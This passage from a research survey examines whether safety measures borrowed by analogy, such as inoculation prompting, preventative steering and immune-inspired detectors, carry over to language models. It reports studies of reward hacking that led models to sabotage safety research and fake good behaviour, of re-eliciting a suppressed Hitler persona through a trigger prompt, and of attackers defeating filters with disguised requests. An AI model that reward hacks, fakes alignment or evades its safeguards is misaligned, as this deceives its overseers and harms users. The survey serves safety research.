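| Qwen-2-7B | persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit | four of five instructions reduced the abuse |

Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each instruction elicited the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of the five cases they tested, instructions that elicited it more strongly tended to protect the model better, with correlation coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth case, Qwen-2-7B on coding, no instruction elicited any cheating but inoculation still worked, so the "less surprise" explanation is probably incomplete.

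The wording of an inoculation prompt can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected Gemma against learning flattery, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. In preliminary experiments, longer training sometimes weakened the protection. Two of the six models also became more willing to misbehave when asked. Developers also have to know which behaviour to name, though they can describe it in fairly general terms. Tan and colleagues used the single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to reduce emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, cheating on tests and even unpopular tastes in art and music.

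Anthropic tested the method on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by ending a program before the tests run. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that models that learned to reward hack in Anthropic's own coding environments also sabotaged safety research and faked good behaviour. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, even though the model kept hacking. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

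Attempts to reproduce the result on open models have had mixed success. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, running each version five times. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned, but inoculated ones scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting in Olmo-7B. On two of their tests, misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts. However, they ran each instruction only once, and reward hacking caused little misalignment in comparable runs, so the method had little to prevent.

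Inoculation prompting seems less dependable when the goal is to prevent the hacking itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared it with penalties for detected hacks in a small model, Qwen3-4B. The prompts gave only modest protection, and their effect varied considerably from run to run.

### Preventative steering

Developers can also supply the unwanted trait with a steering vector. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues calculated vectors for traits such as malice. Ordinary activation steering would subtract such a vector while the model runs. In preventative steering, developers add the vector during training and remove it afterwards. The model then doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. When Anthropic announced the work, it loosely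 compared the method to a vaccine.

*Inoculation prompting*, a post from Wichers's group, describes preventative steering as a variant of the group's method. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found that the two differ in important ways. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers, then had a language model score how malicious its later answers were from 0 to 100. They also trained it on the same kind of answers written in capitals, to see how much each defence interfered with learning a harmless habit.

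| Defence during training | Malice score | Answers in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| none | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| inoculation prompting, with three alternating instructions | 31.5 | 54.8% |
| preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8% |

At these settings, both methods prevented more than half of the malice but also about half of the harmless use of capitals. Stronger settings stopped nearly all the malice and the capitals.

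The methods differed much more when the model was already malicious. Steering lowered the score by 61 points compared with further training on malicious data without a defence, while the three instructions lowered it by 0.7 points. A single fixed instruction did somewhat better in a mildly malicious model, but still far worse than steering.

The surprise explanation fits prompting better than steering. Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompts made the malicious examples easier to predict, as expected, while steering could make them harder to predict. Steering reversed the training signal along the direction of the trait, so training pushed the model away from malice. Removing that part of the signal weakened the protection from steering but not from prompting.

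Steering can also affect behaviour that its users didn't intend to change. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on data that taught them to make things up, and steered against that trait. At the strongest setting, the models still showed the trait at 70% or more, but the share of harmful requests they fulfilled on one benchmark fell by 39 to 85 percentage points. Part of this drop may have offset damage from the training data, which, without steering, left the models far too willing to help with such requests.

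Steering against flattery had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark and fell on another. Each figure comes from a single run. Scores for general knowledge and coherence showed little sign of any of these changes, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed them.

### Where the comparison with vaccines fails

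After vaccination, memory cells recognise the germ and attack it, so a later exposure normally triggers the body's defences. An inoculated model has learned the unwanted behaviour in the context of an instruction, so a reminder of that context can instead bring the behaviour back.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 distinctively formatted ones whose answers matched Hitler's biography. Asked its name in that format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. But when the researchers included the instruction at test time, the rate rose to nearly 100% in the runs where inoculation had worked. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also often restored the Hitler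 persona.

The triggers can also look harmless. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model did not give such answers with the same prompt.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in two sizes of Qwen2.5, prompts that brought back a suppressed behaviour tended to put the model in an internal state close to its state during inoculated training. Similarity between these states predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning, which suggests that a filter for phrases like the original instruction would miss some triggers.

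These results could mean that the instruction is only a label, and the model would have tied everything it learned to any other fixed text. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, warn that researchers can mistake this effect for inoculation. The effect would suppress wanted and unwanted traits alike, whereas true inoculation mainly suppresses the trait that the instruction describes.

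Such labelling probably explains some of the measured protection, but not all of it. In the experiments by Grant and colleagues, models trained with random or neutral sentences kept 95 to 97% of their malice. But a single fixed instruction protected better than several alternating ones, as one would expect if the exact wording served partly as a label.

Developers have tried several ways to make the behaviour harder to bring back:

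- Training on the model's own answers. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 learn to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. With that prompt restored, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own.
- Adding ordinary examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) mixes in good examples under neutral, unrelated or opposite prompts, so that fewer prompts act as triggers and the model keeps more of what it should learn.
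- Replacing the words. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that written instructions often failed to elicit harmful advice, perhaps because the models refused. It uses a small set of added weights instead.

Africa and Holmes replaced the instruction with a new token that users cannot type. They taught a model what the token meant, used it as the inoculation prompt, and deleted it before release. With an ordinary English instruction, typing that instruction again made one model give misaligned answers 32% of the time, even after good examples were mixed in. With the deleted token, the figure was 0.1%.

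The behaviour is still in the network, however. An attacker with access to the weights could find strings that brought much of it back in two of the three models. The method also failed for flattery and harassment.

An inoculation prompt also has to be present during the harmful training, whereas a vaccine is given before infection. Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could be protected beforehand. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training environments. The model seemed to accept this view and defended it in debate. But the documents made its later misalignment worse. When the model learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

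O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* by both preparing the model beforehand and marking the harmful data. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing AIs that misbehave only when a special token is present, then included the token while training the model on risky advice. This reduced the rate of risky advice from 49% to 21% and the rate of wider misalignment from 41% to 17%.

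The same token without the documents did not help, which is further evidence that labelling alone does not explain the effect. But ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well, even with 64 different wordings of the instruction. The result also did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

None of these failures counts against inoculation prompting where direct tests have shown that it works, because those tests did not rely on immune memory. Wichers's group already had the method when Daniel Tan suggested the name, so the vaccine analogy did not lead them to it. A developer who takes the name literally, however, might expect an inoculated model to resist harmful data in later training, and might not think to test it with prompts that resemble the original training.

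### Computer defences modelled on the immune system

Artificial immune systems borrow much more from biology. As T cells mature in the thymus, the body gives them receptors with largely random shapes and destroys most of those that bind strongly to its own proteins. The survivors can recognise germs that the body has never met. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, turned this process, called negative selection, into a way to detect viruses and other unauthorised changes to files:

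1. Collect strings of data that represent the normal state of the computer.
2. Generate random strings as candidate detectors.
3. Discard every candidate that matches a normal string.
4. Compare new data with the remaining detectors, and raise an alarm if any of them matches.

The method needs no examples of attacks, which also made it attractive for detecting intruders in computer networks. The third step is difficult because few candidates survive it when there are many normal strings. If strings have 32 bits and two of them match when they agree in at least eight neighbouring positions, about 5% of random pairs match. Assuming matches are independent, about one candidate in 180 survives comparison with 100 normal strings, but only one in 34,000 survives comparison with 200. Jungwon Kim and Peter Bentley (2001) tested negative selection on real network traffic and concluded that generating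 enough detectors this way was impractical.

Later versions described each network connection by a list of measurements, such as its duration and the amount of data sent. Each connection is then a point in a space with one dimension per measurement, and each detector covers a ball around its own point. If every measurement runs from 0 to 1, the space is a cube. The table shows how much of the cube is filled by the largest ball that fits inside it.

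| Measurements | Share of the cube covered | Balls of that size needed, at the very least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 2 |
| 3 | 52% | 2 |
| 10 | 0.25% | about 400 |
| 20 | 0.0000025% | about 41 million |

Larger balls cover more of the space but are more likely to include normal connections and cause false alarms. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005) tried negative selection with detectors of varying size on KDD Cup 1999, a standard network dataset with 41 measurements per connection. They found that it detected fewer attacks than ordinary statistical methods.

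The body faces an easier version of the problem, because T cells inspect short fragments of proteins, many only eight to eleven amino acids long. It also makes new T cells continually and has other defences when they miss something. Forrest and colleagues copied the way the body selects detectors but not these conditions.

Michael Elberfeld and Johannes Textor later showed that, for strings, a program can calculate which data the full set of detectors would match without generating each detector. This avoids the impractical amount of computation for the kind of matching described above, but it abandons the random search that Forrest and colleagues had copied from the immune system.

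## What the cases show about the evidence a transfer needs

How much structure a measure borrows from its source is a poor guide to whether it will work. The artificial immune system copied its source closely but detected intruders poorly, while inoculation prompting took only its name from vaccination and often works. The table compares the main cases, including a few that carried over a finding rather than a safety measure.

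| What moved | Shared structure | How anyone established it | Difference that mattered | Tested in the target? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| critical exponents, from fluids to magnets | the same fixed point | derivation and measurement | critical temperatures differ | yes | succeeded |
| Hawking radiation, from fluids to black holes | the equation for waves near a horizon | derivation, under unverified conditions | unknown physics at very short distances | no | unsettled |
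| training settings, from a large data set to a smaller one | the order in which networks learn patterns | derivation | the amount of data, which the derivation corrects for | yes, in simulation | succeeded |
| early safety training, from kittens to language models | early learning that shuts out later learning | equations and tests on small networks | later training can still change a model's values | yes | no general benefit from starting first |
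| easy text first, from children to language models | gradual exposure | assumption | simple speech may not be why children learn efficiently | yes | no consistent benefit from ordering by hand |
| feedback control, from machines to language models | a measured error and a correction | approximation of each layer as linear | no sensor measures harm | yes | less toxic text, but no guarantee of safety |
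| voting, from hardware to software | parallel parts and a voter | assumption | programs share design faults | yes | fewer failures, but far more than independence predicts |
| voting, from software to AI models | parallel judges and a vote | assumption | models share errors | yes | small gains, and sometimes worse than the best member |
| protection of hubs, from epidemics to banks | trouble that spreads along links | simple models, then bank data | runs and falling prices also spread trouble | adopted without a controlled test | banks more resilient, but for several possible reasons |
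| protection of hubs, from scale-free models to the Internet | the number of links per node | incomplete maps | where the hubs are | on maps of routers | misjudged the weak points |
| slow recovery as an alarm, from lakes to depression | fluctuations near a tipping point | assumption | relapses may not be tipping points | yes | missed about two-thirds of relapses |
| vaccination, to inoculation prompting | controlled exposure to something harmful | nobody did, since the name came after the method | no immune memory | yes | often works, for other reasons |
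| negative selection, from T cells to computer networks | random detectors, minus those that match normal data | copying of the procedure | far more possibilities to cover | yes | impractical |

Most of the differences that mattered do not appear in the structure that source and target share. People learned that programs share bugs by running them, and learned where the Internet's hubs are by tracing routers. Comparing diagrams more carefully would not have revealed either fact.

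### When a measured effect carries over

Statisticians can sometimes calculate how well a measure will work in a new setting before anyone tries it there. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) calls an effect transportable if experiments in the source setting and observations of the target setting are enough to determine the effect in the target. In the paper's main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond the same way in both cities, the researchers can average the trial's effects across age groups, weighting each group by its share of New York's population.

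The same calculation works for an AI safeguard. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests in plain language (type A) but only 20% of those in disguise (type B), for instance as scenes in a novel. At the company that tested the filter, 80% of harmful requests are type A. At a second company, 30% are. The filter's overall success rates are then

source: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%

target: 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%

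In Pearl and Bareinboim's notation, the general formula is

P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × P\*(*z*)

Here *y* is the outcome, do(*x*) means someone applies the measure, *z* is the type of case, and the asterisk marks the target. The second company only has to count its requests of each type, without trying the filter.

The calculation assumes that no other difference between the companies affects the outcome. Suppose the second company's users write in a language the filter handles badly, so it blocks only 50% of their plain requests. The true figure is then 29%, and the second company could not detect the error from the first company's tests or from its own count of request types.

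Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions explicit in a selection diagram. They remark that researchers tend to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". The diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect and a square wherever the two populations might differ. In the example, a square points to the type of request, because the mix differs. No square points to the outcome, which amounts to a claim that the filter handles each type as well at one company as at the other. Someone who knew nothing about the target would have to add a square to every variable, and then the experiment in the source would be useless.

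How the cases are divided into types also matters. Suppose the first company sorts requests by length instead of by disguise. If 90% of its short requests are in plain language, the filter blocks 83% of them. If only 40% of the second company's short requests are in plain language, the same filter blocks 48% of them. Language skill raises the same problem in Pearl and Bareinboim's example, because it may only stand in for age. New Yorkers with a given level of skill may differ in age from people in Los Angeles with the same level, and so respond differently to the treatment. The data alone may not show whether skill is only a stand-in for age, so choosing the right formula takes causal knowledge as well as statistics.

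Even with the right types, reweighting corrects only for differences in how common each type is. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) describes two deeper kinds of difference. First, the same factor may have a different or even opposite effect. Extra teaching may help students in one school but harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs it. Second, the causal path may be missing altogether. The cases above include both kinds. Hubs spread disease but may stabilise ecosystems, and a language model has no immune memory.

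These requirements limit where researchers can use the method. Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025), in *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, found 64 studies that had transported a numerical effect. Of these, 20 set out to answer a practical question rather than develop the method. All 20 carried an effect from one group of people to another, so much of the mechanism was probably the same. Nobody has a comparable list of types for carrying a success rate from lakes or banks to language models.

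Transfers between two AI models, or between two uses of the same model, fit the method better. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of a steering vector that makes GPT-4 honest on one set of prompts. Transportability methods address whether the vector would also work on other prompts, in other models or after release, but interpretability researchers have largely not adopted these methods.

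### The extrapolator's circle

Learning enough about a target to justify a transfer can make the transfer unnecessary. Suppose a measure works in the source because changing X changes Z, and changing Z changes Y. To be confident that it will work in the target, a researcher might check that both links hold there. But the researcher would then know that X affects Y in the target without relying on the source. The philosophers LaFollette and Shanks raised this problem in the 1990s, and Daniel Steel later developed it as the extrapolator's circle.

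Bank regulators, for example, calculated the capital surcharge from records of bank losses and did not need data on epidemics. Similarly, *PRISM* (2026), a study of how well safety interventions carry over from one language model to another, finds that fitting the intervention directly in the receiving model is a competitive option.

Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, treats a source's usefulness as a matter of degree. A source is useful to the extent that a different result there would change the conclusion about the target or how confident we should be in it. The evidence for inoculation prompting would be just as strong if vaccines had never worked, so vaccination adds nothing to it. By contrast, physicists would expect a different critical exponent in an unmeasured uniaxial magnet if fluids had a different one.

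*Models and mechanisms*, a paper on research with animals, states that a solution must justify a transfer despite causal differences between source and target, and work with limited information about the target. Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the source, then compare only the stages where the two systems are likely to differ, preferably late stages that every effect has to pass through.

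His example is aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin that causes cancer in several animal species, though some are much more susceptible than others because they metabolise it differently. People exposed to the toxin had high rates of liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. On Steel's account, researchers did not have to trace every step of the toxin's metabolism in humans, because if exposure changes a late stage that leads directly to cancer in humans, differences at earlier stages have not blocked the effect. The philosopher Julian Reiss has questioned whether the researchers avoided the circle.

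Khosrowi also points out that a new policy or safety measure has left no traces in its target, whereas people had already been exposed to aflatoxin, so researchers could look for traces of its mechanism in them. Insecticide-treated bed nets reduce malaria only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Health records from a region that has never had the nets can't show what people there would do with them. Researchers can still learn about part of the mechanism before distributing any nets, by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents how they would use a net.

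AI developers can often make a partial check of this kind. If inoculation prompting works by making bad examples less surprising, a developer can measure how surprising the examples are to a new model, with and without the instruction, before training it. The check is only partial because Steel's method requires every effect to pass through the stage that researchers compare, and inoculation prompting does not seem to work through surprise alone. It could help a developer choose an instruction to try, but it couldn't replace a test of the trained model.

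### Five grades of evidence

The cases suggest a rough ranking of the evidence for a transfer, according to what it entitles someone to do.

| Evidence | Example | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| shared vocabulary | "inoculation" for both vaccines and prompts | proposing a measure and trying it cheaply |
| matching curves | sensitivity to poor vision in kittens and networks | an experiment to find out whether the cause is the same |
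| a shared equation whose assumptions someone has checked in the target | pathways that compete to learn the same feature | a quantitative prediction and a limited trial, with other safeguards in place |
| a derivation of which details are irrelevant | critical exponents of fluids and magnets | predictions about untested systems, for the quantities the derivation covers |
| a test of the measure in the target | inoculation prompting against the effects of reward hacking in Claude models | relying on the measure under conditions like those of the test |

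Shared vocabulary and matching curves can occur without a shared mechanism. A population that collapses by chance can produce the same curve as one approaching a tipping point. The best follow-up is an experiment that would come out differently if the resemblance were accidental. In the work on critical periods, disabling one feature in the open pathway was such a test.

An equation is not much better until someone has checked its assumptions, as engineers did when they measured where the Reynolds analogy holds.

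A derivation is especially valuable for future AI models, which nobody can test yet. But it may leave out a quantity the safeguard needs, such as a threshold. Khosrowi similarly argues that showing a measure will have some effect in the target requires weaker assumptions than showing how large the effect will be. Safety decisions often depend on the size. A filter that blocks some harmful requests may be worth adding, but a company that plans to replace another safeguard with it has to know how many it blocks.

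Developers can test a borrowed safety measure directly in AI without a theory of how the two fields are similar, but the test needs a control. *PRISM* reports that adding random directions to Llama-3.1-8B's activations reduced the model's rate of unsafe behaviour by 10 to 15 percentage points, from about 54%. A developer who tested only a borrowed steering vector and saw a similar improvement might wrongly attribute it to the vector's meaning.

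A test result also applies only to conditions like those of the test. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a treatment policy that works in one hospital may fail in another with different staffing or record-keeping. It recommends stating each claim with the site, the patients, the workflow, the system's authority to act and the evaluation design. A claim about a safeguard for language models should likewise include the model version, the kinds of request and the tools the model could use. If any of these change, developers have to ask whether the old test still applies.

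### Higher stakes and adaptive opponents

The amount of testing a safeguard needs depends on how much harm a failure would do. If a safeguard passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That may be good enough for a filter against rude language, but not for one that blocks instructions for making a biological weapon. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. When a failure could do that much harm, a borrowed safeguard should be one of several, and developers should check that the others don't share its weaknesses.

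Even a very low failure rate offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 10,000. Someone who sends 10,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. An attacker who learns from each failure needs fewer attempts.

Opponents also change the mix of cases that the transport formula treats as fixed. In the earlier example, the filter blocks 41% of harmful requests at the second company. If attackers notice that it misses most disguised requests and send only those, it blocks 20%. They may then invent a disguise that the first company never saw. A model that tries to get around its own safeguards would cause the same problem. Developers therefore have to test the safeguard against people or models trying to defeat it, and repeat the tests as attacks improve.

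### From student dropout to AI regulation

Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that lessons from research on student dropout apply to AI regulation. His evidence comes from CAPIRE, a framework for studying the progress of engineering students at the National University of Tucumán in Argentina. Up to fourteen required courses there must be taken in sequence, so an early failure can delay a student for years. In simulations, higher pass rates and looser enrolment rules had modest effects on their own, but considerably larger ones when combined with a less rigid curriculum.

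Paz draws five principles from this work. For example, regulators should map how AI systems depend on one another instead of only sorting them into risk categories, and should simulate how companies will respond to a rule before adopting it. He says the transfer is "not analogical but structural" because education and AI are both complex adaptive systems. In both, effects can be out of proportion to their causes, patterns arise from interactions, actions feed back into later conditions, participants adapt to the rules, and past choices limit later ones.

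Paz's evidence for the transfer is a shared vocabulary of five properties, with no equation or measurement that covers both fields. Many systems fit the same description and still respond differently to the same change. For instance, extra links destabilise May's random ecosystems but can make it harder for failures to spread in simplified models of banks. The prior association is also incomplete, because the evidence that redesigning the curriculum helps comes from a simulation of programmes at one university. Paz's premise that small changes in a complex system can have large and unexpected effects weakens the case for the transfer, because it makes a lesson from one such system less likely to hold in another.

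Some of his principles are still good advice, but they apply to any forecast and have little to do with education. Early versions of CAPIRE predicted dropout impressively well because they used information that nobody has when a student enrols, such as later course results. A regulator who assesses an AI system before release should likewise not rely on facts that emerge only once the system is in use.

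Paz also expects companies to split an AI system into components that each fall below the threshold for strict regulation. This is plausible, but the evidence has to come from companies, not from students who choose courses to satisfy enrolment rules. He acknowledges that AI governance lacks the detailed data universities have, and that AI companies have far more power to influence the rules. He describes his framework as a template that nobody has implemented. His argument justifies testing his ideas in simulations and small trials, but not replacing existing rules with them.

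### A safety argument by analogy

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and catalogued the kinds of argument that an AI safety case can contain. One is the argument by analogy that a new system is safe because it resembles one that has proved safe. They recommend it mainly for a new system that still lacks enough evidence of its own, and they warn that such analogies get weaker the more the two systems differ.

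Their example is a new diagnostic tool with the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed, so the developer infers that the new tool is safe. This argument is much stronger than the one from education because the two tools do the same job with nearly the same parts, and the developer can list the differences.

But the interface may be the difference that matters. Suppose the tool misses 5% of tumours, and the old interface made doctors record their own opinion before seeing the tool's. If the doctors caught 90% of the tumours the tool missed, only 0.5% went undetected. If the new interface shows the tool's answer first and the doctors just accept it, 5% go undetected. A tumour is then ten times as likely to be missed, even though the model is the same. Lee and colleagues observe elsewhere in the paper that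 an AI system's safety depends on its interfaces and on how people work with it.

Steel's method suggests that the developer should have doctors use both interfaces on past cases with known diagnoses and compare their final decisions, since the interface can affect a diagnosis only through those decisions. The developer doesn't need to repeat every study of the old tool. If the decisions are equally good with both interfaces, the two-year record becomes much better evidence for the new tool. Until then, the analogy justifies a supervised trial.

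Developers also have to renew the argument when the model changes. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on another company's model, which that company may update without the developer's control. In their second example, a language model is judged safe because two earlier versions were safe in use and the new one does at least as well on safety benchmarks. That inference is riskier than the one about the interface, because greater capability can weaken a safeguard, as it has weakened the monitoring of written reasoning. The old benchmarks might not detect that weakening.

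### Can a general list work?

Norton's *A Material Theory of Induction* argues that all inductive inference depends on facts that hold only in particular domains, so no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones. If he is right, a list of grades may seem pointless. The cases support him. Inoculation prompting often works, although the analogy had only a shared name behind it. A shared equation supported the conservation of heat, which was false. Nobody could have predicted either outcome from the grade of the evidence alone.

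The grades have the more modest purpose of describing how well someone has investigated the fact that a transfer depends on, and limiting what anyone should do before investigating it further. This is consistent with Norton's view that people can assess and control the risk of an inference by examining the support for the fact behind it. The fact differs from case to case. For redundant programs it is whether they fail on the same inputs, for a warning signal it is whether the system is approaching the right kind of tipping point, and for the diagnostic tool it is whether doctors still notice its mistakes.

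No list can fully replace judgement. Two engineers may agree that a safeguard has passed a test in the target but disagree about whether the test was close enough to real use. To settle that, they would have to find out more about how people use the system and who might attack it.
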